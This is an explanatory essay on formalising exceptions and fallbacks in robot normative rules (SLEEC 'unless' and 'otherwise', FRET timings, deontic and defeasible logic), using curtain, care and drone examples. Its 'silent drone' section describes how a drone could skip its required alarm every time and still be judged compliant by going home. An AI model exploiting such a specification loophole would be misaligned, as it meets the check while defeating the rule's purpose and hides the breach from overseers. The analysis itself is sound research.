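Suppose a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains at minute 0 and undresses at minute 5, and the robot reaches the window at minute 20.

| Minute | Event | Is the user undressed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user asks for the curtains | No |
| 5 | None | Yes |
| 20 | The robot opens the curtains | Yes |

In the trace semantics, this robot has complied. Feng and colleagues evaluate the rule's condition, including the exception, in the state where the trigger occurs. The user was dressed at minute 0, so the duty arose, and later values of `underDressed` don't affect it. A robot that notices at minute 20 that the user is undressed, and leaves the curtains closed until minute 30, breaks the rule. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) repeats this definition, again testing the condition when the trigger occurs.

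The tock-CSP semantics gives the same result. The process reads `underDressed` before the first tick after the request, then waits for the curtains to open without reading the measure again.

Likewise, if the user is undressed when they ask at minute 0 and dressed by minute 5, the robot never acquires a duty, and the user has to ask again. Under the trace semantics, the ban in `Curtain1` still runs to minute 30. A second request at minute 6 creates a duty to open the curtains by minute 36. The robot can obey both by waiting until just after minute 30, but the user is then left in the dark for nearly half an hour after getting dressed, because they were undressed when they first asked.

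The cooking robot must call emergency support after a fall, but if the user is responsive and does not assent, it must not call for one minute. Suppose the user refuses help and loses consciousness forty seconds later. If the robot checks the exception only once, the ban on calling ends after a minute, but the robot still has no duty to call under this rule unless it detects the fall again as a new event.

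One argument for checking an exception only once, when the request is made, is that this fixes the robot's duty from then on. The planner has a stable goal, and an inspector can later work out what the robot had to do from a log of that moment. The timing of the check makes no difference for some exceptions, such as one about which floor the room is on, because the answer won't change in the two minutes that `Curtain3` allows. It matters for exceptions about people, who may undress, calm down or faint while the robot is on its way.

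### Where the two semantics disagree

An author who moves a rule from one tool to the other should check the cases below.

| Case | tock-CSP | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| A response with no "within" | May come at any later time | Must come at the moment of the trigger |
| A second trigger before the response to the first | Not accepted | Creates a second obligation |
| The last instant of a ban | The ban is over | The ban still applies |

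The difference in the last row hardly matters for curtains, but the one in the first row can reverse which of two rules is stricter. The firefighting drone has one rule, `when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm`, and another that adds "within 2 seconds". Getir Yaman and colleagues call the rule without a deadline weaker and conclude that an author can delete it. Feng and colleagues leave out a time limit when it is zero, so under their definition the rule without a deadline requires the alarm to sound at the moment the camera starts. That is stricter than two seconds, so the rule to delete would be the one with the deadline.

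Feng and colleagues rely on this convention in one of their examples. One rule requires the robot to signal when the user asks for the curtains to be opened, unless the user is undressed. Another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. Feng and colleagues conclude that these two rules make the 30-minute rule superfluous. That is true only if the robot must signal immediately. If it could wait an hour to signal, it could obey both rules and still miss the 30-minute deadline.

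While the York process is waiting for the curtains to open, it accepts only the opening itself and ticks until the deadline, so it has no step for a second request. But users repeat themselves, and a robot's designer has to decide what a repeated request means.

The trace semantics gives an answer, but it can make `Curtain1` impose conflicting requirements. For example, a calm, dressed user asks at minute 0 for the curtains to be opened, undresses at minute 5, and asks again at minute 10. The first request requires the robot to open the curtains by minute 30. The second, made while the user is undressed, forbids the robot to open them from minute 10 to minute 40. Unless the curtains were already open before the second request, the robot will break the rule whatever it does.

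### Exceptions that begin later

An author who wants the robot to react when the user undresses halfway through can write the rule in a few ways, but none is as simple as using "unless".

The obvious way to write the exception is as a separate rule triggered by the change of state: `when UserUndresses then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`. This forbids the robot to open the curtains from minute 5 onward, but it does not cancel the duty to open them that began at minute 0. The robot then has two incompatible obligations, and the rule's author needs some way to rank them.

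It is better to move the trigger closer to the act. The author splits the task in two and attaches the exception to the second part:

```
Walk  when OpenCurtainRequest then AtWindow within 29 minutes
Open  when AtWindow then OpenCurtain within 1 minutes
      unless underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

The robot now checks the user's state of dress when it reaches the window. If the user undressed at minute 5 and the robot arrives at minute 20, the exception applies and the robot leaves the curtains alone. Up to a minute can still pass between the check and the action, but the author can shorten this gap. The signalling rules of Feng and colleagues split the task in a similar way, but they attach the exception to the first rule, so the robot checks it only when the request is made.

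The author can also add a checkpoint by means of "otherwise", the word that introduces a response for when the first one has not happened in time:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 10 minutes
     otherwise {OpenCurtain within 20 minutes unless underDressed}
     unless underDressed
```

In both semantics, the robot checks the exceptions inside an "otherwise" response when the first deadline expires. Here, it checks again at minute 10, and the duty lapses if the user has undressed. This version misses a user who undresses at minute 11, after that check. Also, because the second "unless" is bare, it removes the duty to open the curtains but doesn't forbid the robot from opening them.

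Rule writers should be careful about testing such rules with the York conflict check, because it can miss some clashes. It gives each measure a single value, the first that either rule reads, and keeps that value for the rest of the run. The check can therefore find clashes caused by the timing of events, but not clashes caused by a measure changing during the run, such as when the user is dressed for the first rule and undressed for the second.

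### "Until", "eventually" and the other timings in FRET

The SLEEC language has only one timing word, "within". *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) adds more timing words by building SLEEC rules into FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool that NASA developed for safety-critical systems. Engineers write FRET requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETish, which the tool translates into temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always, next, eventually or until something else happens.

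The first version of this extension did not represent time. In *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, Mirani used a variant of the curtain rule about opening a window, and acknowledged that her obligations had to take effect immediately, although many real requirements allow some time. *Extending FRET with SLEEC Rules*, a companion paper for TACAS 2026 by Mirani, Inverardi, Pelliccione, Raimondi and Troquard, also leaves out scopes and timings. It covers how to work out which obligations a robot has and how to monitor whether it meets them.

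In SLEECinFRET, a rule with two exceptions has this form, where "IWC" stands for "in which case" and the parts in square brackets are optional:

```
[SCOPE mode] IF C0 THEN [T0] O0,
    UNLESS C1 IWC [T1] O1,
    UNLESS C2 IWC [T2] O2
```

The scope restricts the whole rule to part of the robot's operation. It can be "in", "before", "after" or "notIn" some mode, or one of the stricter forms "onlyIn", "onlyBefore" and "onlyAfter". Each response has its own timing (T0, T1 or T2), which the rule's author chooses from "immediately", "next", "always", "never", "eventually", "until", "before", "for", "within" and "after". The tool splits the rule into n + 1 FRETish requirements using the right-nested translation of Troquard and colleagues. The first is "Whenever (C0 & !C1) Component shall [T0] satisfy O0", where "!" means "not".

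"Until" is the most useful addition for the curtain rule. In the SLEEC language, the author of `Curtain1` had to guess how long someone might stay undressed. Thirty minutes is too long for a user who dresses in five and too short for one who falls asleep. With the new timings, the author can tie the ban to its reason:

```
IF user_asks THEN within 30 minutes open,
    UNLESS undressed IWC until !undressed keep_closed,
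    UNLESS highly_distressed IWC immediately open
```

The ban now ends when the user is dressed. If the user becomes highly distressed before then, the ban continues unless the author has added that to the end condition, as in `until (!undressed | highly_distressed)`, where the bar means "or". This lets an author write exceptions that arise during a ban, provided they think of them in advance.

"Eventually" means that a duty has no deadline but the robot must still carry it out some day. The SLEEC language has no exact equivalent. If a rule omits "within", the duty is due immediately in the trace semantics, while in tock-CSP the robot can put it off forever without breaking the rule at any moment.

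Scopes are less precise, because each rule has just one. They suit a rule that applies only at night or only while the robot is dressing someone. But the exception for darkness lifts the privacy clause and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged, so it still has to go into a condition.

None of this by itself handles the case where the user undresses at minute 5. The thirty-minute duty begins when the user has asked and is dressed, and undressing later does not cancel it. The result may even be worse than before, because FRET's conditions are plain variables, with no distinction between events and measures. If the robot's software keeps `user_asks` true for as long as a request is outstanding, the condition "asked and undressed" becomes true at minute 5, and the ban starts while the duty from minute 0 is still running. SLEECinFRET also has no "otherwise" yet, so an author cannot add a checkpoint.

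One remedy is to drop the thirty minutes and require the robot to open the curtains "immediately" whenever there is an outstanding request and the user is dressed. This leaves no duty over from an earlier moment, but it gives the robot no time to cross the room. Another remedy is to put the exception into the duty itself and require that, within thirty minutes, either the curtains are open or the user is undressed. The duty then lapses at minute 5, as it should. But this is Quine's "or" again, and because "or" is symmetric, a dressing robot could also satisfy the formula by undressing the user.

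## When is a rule overridden, and when is it broken?

Suppose a user asks the robot to open the curtains, and half an hour later they are still closed. If the user was undressed when they asked, the exception applied and the robot did nothing wrong, but otherwise it has broken its rule. What the robot should do next may depend on which of these happened. Philosophers have studied this difference in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The problems they ran into also affect "unless" and "otherwise" in the SLEEC language.

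### Two duties at once

The textbook system, standard deontic logic, adds one symbol to ordinary logic. O(p) means "it ought to be that p", and p is forbidden when O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". Three principles govern the symbol:

- N: if p is a logical truth, then O(p).
- K: if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q), where → means "if … then".
- D: O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true.

Let c mean that the robot opens the curtains. If the user's request creates the duty O(c) and the user's privacy creates the duty O(¬c), the two duties contradict D. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so one conflict between duties makes the whole set of rules useless.

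Someone who believes in real moral dilemmas may want to drop D. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that a single dilemma then makes everything obligatory, including that "the robot floods the bathroom".

1. "If c, then if not c, x" is a logical truth, because c and ¬c cannot both hold. By N, O(c → (¬c → x)).
2. From this and O(c), K gives O(¬c → x).
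3. From that and O(¬c), K gives O(x).

The same steps work for ¬x, so flooding the bathroom is forbidden as well as obligatory.

Translations of SLEEC rules can avoid this by giving the two duties separate names. Mirani and colleagues make `do_not_open_window` a separate variable in their rule about a window. This distinguishes a duty not to open the window, O(¬p), from the absence of a duty to open it, ¬O(p). The software treats `open_window` and `do_not_open_window` as unrelated variables, so both can be true without contradiction, but it will not detect a clash between them unless the rule's author adds that they exclude each other.

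### Adding to the condition

Most duties are conditional. In standard deontic logic, "if the user asks, the robot ought to open the curtains" becomes either "asked → O(c)" or "O(asked → c)". Both versions allow strengthening the antecedent, which means adding conditions to the "if" part. Someone who asks while undressed has still asked, so the rule also implies that if the user asks and is undressed, the robot ought to open the curtains. Adding the exception as a second rule, "if the user asks and is undressed, the robot ought not to open the curtains", therefore gives the robot two contradictory duties whenever an undressed user asks.

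If a conditional duty still holds whatever conditions are added, it cannot have exceptions. The rule's author can avoid a clash between the duty and its exceptions only by writing every exception into the condition from the start, as Troquard and colleagues do when they translate the curtain rule.

*Detachment and defeasibility in deontic logic* (1997) uses strengthening to distinguish defeasible from indefeasible conditional duties: it should be valid only for the indefeasible ones. The same goes for inferring that q ought to be from "if p, then q ought to be" and the fact that p. Under the curtain rule, the request alone therefore does not settle what the robot ought to do.

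A logic that bans strengthening is too weak, however. The robot should be able to conclude from "open the curtains when asked" that it ought to open them when asked on a Tuesday. Logicians call this the irrelevance problem. Van der Torre and Tan's *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations* proposes a logic that avoids this problem while still letting a more specific duty override a general one. The logic also has reinstatement, meaning that a duty returns when something defeats its defeater. The curtain rule needs reinstatement for the distressed user, whose original request counts again once distress has lifted the ban.

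### Chisholm's paradox

Exceptions are hard to formalise, and so are duties that arise because someone has failed in another duty, such as paying a fine for an overdue library book. These are called contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed the difficulty with four sentences about a man named Jones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, about a broken promise and an apology, adapts easily to a robot that fails a dressed user. In the formulas, s means that the robot apologises.

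| | Chisholm's version | Curtain version | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | The robot ought to open the curtains. | O(c) |
| 2 | It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming. | It ought to be that if the robot opens them, it does not apologise. | O(c → ¬s) |
| 3 | If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | If the robot does not open them, it ought to apologise. | ¬c → O(s) |
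| 4 | Jones does not go. | The robot does not open them. | ¬c |

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others, but the formulas are inconsistent. By K, the first two give O(¬s), so the robot ought not to apologise. The last two give O(s), so it ought to apologise, and D rules out having both.

Sentences 2 and 3 are both conditionals, but their formulas have the O in different places. Moving it removes the contradiction and creates other problems:

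| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(c → ¬s) | ¬c → O(s) | Contradiction |
| c → O(¬s) | ¬c → O(s) | 2 follows from 4 |
| O(c → ¬s) | O(¬c → s) | 3 follows from 1 |
| c → O(¬s) | O(¬c → s) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 follows from 1 |

In the second row, sentence 2 is true only because its "if" part is false. It would still be true if it required the robot to flood the bathroom after opening the curtains. This version also implies both O(c) and O(s), so the robot ought to open the curtains and apologise for not opening them. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

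In the third row, sentence 3 follows from the duty to open the curtains whatever s stands for, so the robot never acquires a duty to apologise. The first two sentences still imply that it ought not to. The last row implies neither that the robot ought to apologise nor that it ought not to.

### Judging the second-best

One way out is to give conditional duties their own symbol instead of building them from O and "if". In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan contrast two kinds of logic that do this. One kind keeps strengthening and cannot represent Chisholm's sentences consistently. The other, which Bengt Hansson introduced in 1969 and David Lewis developed, treats the condition as a context and determines the duty by what is best within it.

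Hansson's approach ranks possible outcomes from better to worse. For a dressed user who has asked, the best outcome is that the robot opens the curtains and does not apologise. If it leaves them closed, apologising is better than not apologising. "If the curtains stay closed, the robot ought to apologise" is true because the best outcomes with closed curtains include an apology. This doesn't conflict with the duty to open the curtains, which concerns the best outcomes overall. On this approach, the four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the rest.

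This ranking works less well for exceptions. Suppose the best outcomes after a request to open the curtains all have open curtains, and the best outcomes after an undressed user's request all have closed ones. None of the best outcomes after a request can then involve an undressed user, because the curtains would have to be both open and closed. The ranking therefore implies that a user who asks for the curtains to be opened ought to be dressed, even though being undressed in one's own bedroom breaches no duty.

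*DefDiode* (Tan and van der Torre, 1995) handles exceptions with two rankings of situations, one by how ideal they are and one by how normal they are. An undressed user can then make a situation less normal without making it less ideal. A robot that ignores a dressed user makes the situation less ideal, even if the robot does so every day.

Another approach distinguishes two senses of "ought". In a system that José Carmo and Andrew Jones published in 2002, Chisholm's sentences imply that the robot ideally ought to open the curtains and not apologise, but actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem ambiguous in this way. The two duties seem to differ only in when they apply. The duty to keep a promise holds as long as one can still keep it, and the duty to apologise begins once it is settled that one will not. This suits a robot with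 deadlines. Until minute 30 it ought to open the curtains, and after that it ought to apologise.

One of Carmo and Jones's requirements for any solution to the paradox is that the logic must be able to represent that somebody has violated an obligation. The order of events alone does not meet this requirement, since a list of duties in force at minute 31 might contain only "apologise".

### Cancelled, overshadowed or outweighed

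van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, name two ways in which a duty can give way. Another conditional obligation can cancel it, or a violation can overshadow it. A cancelled duty no longer binds, so the robot breaks nothing by leaving the curtains closed for an undressed user. An overshadowed duty still binds, but the robot has already broken it, and the pressing matter is what to do about that.

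Readers cannot tell from the word "unless" alone whether a rule has been overridden or broken. In an example from *Contextual Deontic Logic*, a shopper ought to buy apples or pears but ought not to buy apples. It follows that the shopper ought to buy pears, "unless apples are bought". Buying apples violates the second obligation, yet the clause has the same form as an ordinary exception. Van der Torre and Tan stress that this kind of defeasibility is fundamentally different from the kind that comes from exceptional circumstances.

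Some justified exceptions cancel the reason for an action, while others only outweigh it. The third-floor exception removes the reason for closing the curtains, so the robot owes nobody anything for leaving them open. When a calm, undressed user asks for open curtains, privacy outweighs the user's wish, but that wish is still a reason to open them. Ross's prima facie duties work the same way: a more pressing duty can outweigh another, and the outweighed duty can still leave something to be done.

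The curtain rule requires the robot to tell the user why it has left the curtains closed. An explanation seems right after a justified refusal, while an apology fits a breach. If the robot apologised in the same words in both cases, the user could not tell a decision from a malfunction. In the opposite case, where the robot opens the curtains for a distressed user, privacy is overridden. Casadei and colleagues have the robot warn the user at that point, so that the user can cover up.

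In both cases a person had to write the extra duty into the rule. The formal definitions of "unless" do not create such a duty, because when an exception applies, they treat the rule's condition as never met. The trace semantics therefore gives the same verdict whether the curtains opened on time or the user was undressed.

### "Otherwise" and the silent drone

"Otherwise" introduces a fallback for a missed deadline. Getir Yaman and colleagues illustrate it with a rule for their firefighting drone:

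```
Rule2_a when CameraStart and personNearby
        then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
        otherwise GoHome
```

The drone should warn a bystander that it is filming. If it has not sounded its alarm after two seconds, it must fly back to its base.

Feng and colleagues treat such a rule as a chain of obligations. The robot fulfils the chain if it fulfils the first obligation, or if it violates the first at some moment and fulfils the rest from then on. Suppose the camera starts at second 0 with a person nearby, and the drone never sounds its alarm.

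1. At second 2 the time limit has passed without an alarm, so the drone violates the first obligation at that moment.
2. The rest of the chain now applies from second 2. It consists of `GoHome`, which has no time limit and is therefore due at once.
3. If the drone sets off for home at second 2, it fulfils the rest of the chain.
4. The drone has therefore fulfilled the whole chain, and with it the rule.

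This drone gets the same verdict as one that sounded its alarm after a second. Under the definition, the violation in step 1 determines the next response but is not recorded in the final verdict, so someone who reads only the verdict cannot tell that the drone filmed a bystander without a warning. The reason for the drone's silence also doesn't affect the verdict. A drone with a working loudspeaker can therefore skip the alarm every time and still comply, as long as it goes home.

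The York definition in tock-CSP uses a timed interrupt, which replaces one process with another after a set number of ticks. For two ticks the rule waits for the alarm, and then it waits for the drone to go home. The main difference from the trace semantics is again the missing time limit:

| What the drone does | Traces | tock-CSP |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds the alarm at second 1 | Complies | Complies |
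| Stays silent, goes home at second 2 | Complies | Complies |
| Stays silent, goes home at second 10 | Breaks the rule | Complies |
| Stays silent, never goes home | Breaks the rule | Never misses a deadline |

An author who wants the same result in both should give the fallback its own limit, such as `otherwise GoHome within 5 seconds`.

Whether a drone does wrong by not sounding its alarm depends on the purpose of the rule's "otherwise" clause. Getir Yaman and colleagues call the fallback in this clause an "alternative" response. They give two reasons why the alarm might not sound. The loudspeaker may be broken, which is a failure, or another rule may forbid the alarm because the person is too close, which is a justified override. Both cases lead to the same fallback and the same verdict on whether the drone did wrong.

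Mirani and colleagues instead equate "otherwise" with contrary-to-duty obligations, which they say their tool, SLEECinFRET, did not support as of May 2026. On their reading, going home would be the next-best action after a duty had been broken, and a good record should show the breach.

An author can keep the drone's original rule, which has no fallback, alongside `Rule2_a`, so that a silent drone still breaks a rule even if it goes home. But any drone that obeys the original rule also obeys `Rule2_a`, so a tool that looks for superfluous rules will report `Rule2_a` as redundant. Such a tool considers only behaviour that obeys every rule, so it doesn't account for what `Rule2_a` requires of a drone that has broken the original rule. Chisholm's third sentence had the same problem in the version where it followed from the first.

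### Explaining a refusal and apologising for a failure

Used together, "unless" and "otherwise" can keep the two kinds of closed curtains apart. With events for the explanation and the apology, an author could write:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest
then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
     otherwise {Apologise within 1 minutes}
unless underDressed then ExplainRefusal within 1 minutes
```

If the user is undressed when they ask, the robot must give an explanation within a minute and never has to apologize. If the user is dressed and the curtains are still closed at minute 30, it must apologize by minute 31. The curly brackets apply the exception to the whole duty, not just to the apology. A separate rule is still needed to forbid opening the curtains for an undressed user, because this one only replaces the duty to open them.

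The separation between overriding a rule and breaking it can fail if the user asks for the curtains to be opened and then undresses, because another rule then bans opening them. The robot has a good reason to leave them closed, but the original duty still applies, so at minute 30 it has to apologise as if it had failed. The drone that stays silent because the bystander is too close faces a similar problem.

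### Ranking a repaired breach

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, who study the logic of legal rules, designed an operator, ⊗, that preserves the order of preference. "A ⊗ B" means that A is obligatory and that, if A is violated, B becomes obligatory as reparation. "SoundAlarm ⊗ GoHome" is therefore a different norm from "GoHome ⊗ SoundAlarm". Under the first norm, a drone that sounds its alarm is in the ideal situation. One that stays silent and goes home has repaired a violation and ranks second, and one that does neither ranks last. The trace semantics does not distinguish between the first two drones.

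The ranking would help a planner choose the alarm whenever both options are open, and help an inspector see how often a fleet of drones relies on its fallback. It would be misleading if the author meant the two responses to be equal, or if the drone stayed silent for a good reason. The operator marks the first duty as broken, so justified silence needs an exception that cancels the duty beforehand.

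Breaches of different rules are harder to compare. In his thesis, van der Torre describes a driver in Europe who should not exceed 100 km an hour, or 110 if already over 100, or 120 if already over 110. In the United States, the driver has a single limit of 80 miles an hour. A method that counts violations can then rank speeding in Europe as worse than speeding in America, simply because the European limit has more steps. Likewise, a robot that has reached the third "otherwise" of one rule has not necessarily done more harm than a robot that has broken a rule with no fallback.

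## Can an exception be a separate rule with a priority?

So far, the curtain rule has contained its own exceptions. If an author writes them as separate rules instead, a logic must determine which rule prevails. Reiter's default logic, defeasible logic and the philosopher John Horty's theory of reasons do this in different ways.

### Reiter's default logic

Reiter published his default logic in 1980. A default rule in it has three parts:

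`prerequisite : justification / conclusion`

A reasoner that believes the prerequisite may draw the conclusion if the justification is consistent with everything else it believes. In the standard example, the prerequisite is that something is a bird, and the justification and the conclusion are both that it flies. The reasoner concludes that a condor flies, but not that a penguin does, because it knows that penguins don't fly.

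For the curtains, let `open` mean that the robot is to open them and `¬open` that it is to keep them closed. The default and its first exception become:

```
D1   asked : open / open
D2   undressed : ¬open / ¬open
```

Suppose a calm, undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains. Both prerequisites hold. If the reasoner applies D1 first, it believes `open`, and D2 can no longer apply because D2's justification contradicts that belief. Applying D2 first blocks D1 in the same way. Either order produces a set of beliefs to which no further default applies. Reiter called such a set an extension. *Reasons as Defaults*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Horty, describes an extension as a set of conclusions that uses as many of the defaults as it consistently can. This example has two extensions, one with the curtains open and one with them closed.

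A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, while a credulous one accepts whatever is in at least one. The sceptical robot has no duty to open the curtains or to keep them closed, so it could open them on an undressed user without breaking a rule. The credulous robot has both duties. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), which combines defaults with norms, favours credulous reasoning on the ground that a sceptic would discard viable obligations too early. That is reasonable for someone listing the considerations in a case, but a robot still has to either open the curtains or keep them closed.

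The author can remove the unwanted extension by naming the exception in the justification of D1 (∧ means "and"):

```
D1'  asked : open ∧ ¬undressed / open
```

The robot knows that the user is undressed, so the new justification fails and only D2 applies. The single remaining extension has the curtains closed. For the distressed user, the author adds `¬distressed` to the justification of D2 and writes a third default:

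```
D2'  undressed : ¬open ∧ ¬distressed / ¬open
D3   asked ∧ distressed : open / open
```

D3 is necessary because D1' stays blocked. The user is still undressed, and D1' does not account for the distress that defeats the privacy exception.

These defaults give the right answer in every case, but the author had to edit D1 to add the first exception and D2 to add the second, so the exceptions are back inside the rules. Adding other conditions to the justifications also carries a risk, because the set of defaults may then have no extension. A set always has at least one extension if every justification repeats its default's conclusion, as in D1 and D2.

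### Defeasible logic

Donald Nute's defeasible logic lets an author leave the original rule alone. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe it as a logic that people designed from the beginning to run on a computer, and mention a program that copes with hundreds of thousands of rules. It works with a list of facts, three kinds of rule and an ordering:

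- A strict rule, `A → B`, makes B indisputable whenever A is.
- A defeasible rule, `A ⇒ B`, supports B unless contrary evidence defeats it.
- A defeater rule, `A ~> B`, cannot support B, but can prevent the conclusion ¬B.
- A superiority relation, such as `r2 > r1`, determines which of two rules overrules the other.

The superiority relation compares only rules with opposite conclusions. For example, ranking a smoke alarm rule that requires a phone call above a dinner rule that requires a reminder has no effect.

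Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, extend the logic to norms. They write `⇒O` for a rule that creates an obligation and `⇒P` for one that creates a permission. The curtain rule becomes:

```
r1   asked ⇒O open
r2   undressed ⇒O ¬open
r3   asked, distressed ⇒O open
r2 > r1,   r3 > r2
```

From here on, `open` is the act of opening the curtains, and the arrow turns it into a duty. Unless the facts already include the duty, a program proves it as follows:

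1. Find a rule that supports the duty and whose conditions all hold.
2. List every rule with the opposite conclusion, including permissions and defeater rules.
3. For each rule on that list, show either that one of its conditions fails or that an applicable rule on the duty's side outranks it.

Suppose the user asks for the curtains to be opened, is undressed and is highly distressed. To prove a duty to open the curtains, the program can start from r1, because the user has asked. The only opposing rule is r2, which applies because the user is undressed, so the proof needs a rule that outranks r2. r3 outranks it and applies because the user is highly distressed, so the proof succeeds. The program can also try to prove a duty not to open the curtains, starting from r2. The opposing rules are then r1 and r3. r2 outranks r1, but no rule outranks r3, so this proof fails. The program therefore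 concludes that the robot ought to open the curtains.

For a calm user, r3 doesn't apply. The only conflict left is between r1 and r2, and r2 has priority, so the robot has a duty not to open them and no duty to open them.

A rule that supports a conclusion need not defeat every opposing rule itself, because other rules for the same conclusion can defeat them. Antoniou and colleagues compare the two sides to teams, and a team wins if it has a stronger rule against each applicable rule on the other side. In their example, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which are reasons to call it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are reasons not to. The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, so the platypus counts as a mammal, although neither rule in favour outranks both rules against.

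If the author forgets to write `r3 > r2`, those two rules block each other, and the robot has no duty either to open the curtains for the distressed user or to keep them closed. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park and a rule that requires emergency vehicles to enter it. With no priority between the rules, entering is neither forbidden nor obligatory for an emergency vehicle. They prove that their logic never makes an act both obligatory and forbidden, provided the given facts contain no such clash and the priorities do not form a cycle. One conflict therefore cannot make everything obligatory, whereas in standard deontic logic it does.

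A designer can also leave two conflicting rules tied on purpose. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes laws written in this logic for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. One law bans the cube from the centre cell, and another requires it to be there when a sign is red. Neither law has priority over the other, so when the sign is red, the cube is permitted both to enter the cell and to stay out. A further law forbids the arm to move whenever both are permitted. A care robot could have a similar rule that makes it ask the user what to do.

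### Rules that only block

Defeater rules suit exceptions that only cancel a duty, such as the one for the third floor:

```
r4   dressing ⇒O close
d1   highFloor ~> ¬close
```

On the fifth floor, r4 supports a duty to close the curtains, but d1 opposes it. No rule outranks d1, so the proof of that duty fails. The proof of a duty not to close them also fails, because d1 is a defeater and a defeater can't start a proof. The exception doesn't need a priority, since an opposing rule that no other rule outranks is enough to stop a proof.

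Governatori and colleagues show the problem with writing an exception as an ordinary rule. Suppose the law forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless there is a "U-turn permitted" sign, and somebody writes the exception as a duty to make a U-turn where there is a sign. While neither rule has priority, drivers may turn or not. If somebody later gives the exception priority over the ban, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn. A defeater rule avoids this, and so does a permission, such as `highFloor ⇒P ¬close` with priority over r4. The permission has the advantage that other rules can use it as a condition.

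Defeater rules are less reliable as exceptions to exceptions. For the exception that lifts the privacy clause in the dark, an author might write:

```
d2   dark ~> open
d2 > r2
```

In the logic of Antoniou and colleagues, this does not bring back the duty to open the curtains. A proof of that duty from r1 has to overcome r2, which only a strict or defeasible rule can do, and d2 is a defeater. The duty not to open them fails too, because r2 does not outrank d2, so the robot is free to ignore the request. Antoniou and colleagues intend this result. They give the example of a genetically altered penguin that might be able to fly. This possibility casts doubt on the rule that penguins don't fly, but they don't think it revives the conclusion that the animal flies because it is a bird.

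Governatori and colleagues allow a rule of any type to overcome an opposing obligation, which seems to include defeater rules. In their version, d2 overcomes r2, and the robot ought to open the curtains because the user asked. The two papers share an author, Guido Governatori, so anyone writing robot rules should check which version a program uses. Opening the curtains is the better result here, and in the first version the rule writer can get it by replacing d2 with a full rule, `asked, dark ⇒O open`, and ranking that above r2.

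A SLEEC defeater, by contrast, can also replace one duty with another. A single defeasible rule can do the same only if the new duty is the opposite of the old one, as in r2. The cooking robot's duty to put off the mealtime reminder for a busy user takes two rules besides the default:

```
r5   mealTime ⇒O inform
r6   mealTime, occupied ⇒O remindLater
d3   mealTime, occupied ~> ¬inform
```

Without d3, the robot would have to inform the user now and remind them later. Writing `r6 > r5` would not help, because the two duties are not opposites.

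### Reasons that exclude other reasons

John Horty (2012) uses default logic to explain how reasons combine to support an action. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a set of lecture slides, gives the definitions. A default has a premise and a conclusion, and some defaults are stronger than others. A scenario is a set of defaults that a reasoner might go along with. Relative to a scenario, a default is:

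- triggered, if the known facts and the scenario's conclusions imply its premise;
- conflicted, if they imply the opposite of its conclusion;
- defeated, if a stronger triggered default supports a contrary conclusion.

A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The right scenario contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Horty also rules out a default such as "if A, then A", which could otherwise support itself.

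Let Request be `asked → open`, Privacy be `undressed → ¬open`, and Distress be `distressed → open`, from weakest to strongest. For an undressed and distressed user, the right scenario contains only Distress:

| Default | Triggered? | Conflicted? | Defeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes | No | Yes, by Privacy |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Distress |
| Distress | Yes | No | No |

Privacy still defeats Request, even though Distress defeats Privacy. The robot therefore opens the curtains because the user is distressed, not because the user asked. In defeasible logic, the proof could start from the request instead. The robot would open the curtains either way, but it would give different reasons if it had to explain itself.

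The exception for darkness works differently, by excluding the Privacy default. Horty writes `Out(δ)` for "default δ is excluded", and an excluded default cannot be triggered. The exception becomes `dark → Out(Privacy)`. With Privacy excluded, nothing defeats Request, and the robot opens the curtains because the user asked. A defeater rule failed to achieve this in the logic of Antoniou and colleagues.

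An exclusion can have exceptions. Horty's example is a drug that makes everything look red and its antidote. In the curtain example, night could exclude Privacy, and a lit lamp in the bedroom could exclude that exclusion, because people outside can then see in. Privacy is then triggered again and defeats Request.

Several philosophers have treated exclusion as an extreme case of weakening, in which a reason's strength drops to nothing. Horty once built a formal theory like this, where a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. In such a theory, anything that excludes a default also excludes every weaker default. But suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel tells the soldier to ignore the major. The captain's order seems to stand, even though the captain ranks below the major. Likewise, if a care home's manager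 tells the robot to disregard a carer, a resident's request should still stand, even if the resident ranks below the carer.

On Horty's account, a weaker default can't defeat a stronger one but can exclude it from consideration, a view Pollock rejected. This could be dangerous in a robot, because a household preference might exclude a legal duty that outranks it. Horty tentatively suggests protecting the stronger default by adding "and this default is not excluded" to its conclusion. The weaker default then contradicts the stronger one, so the stronger one defeats it as usual.

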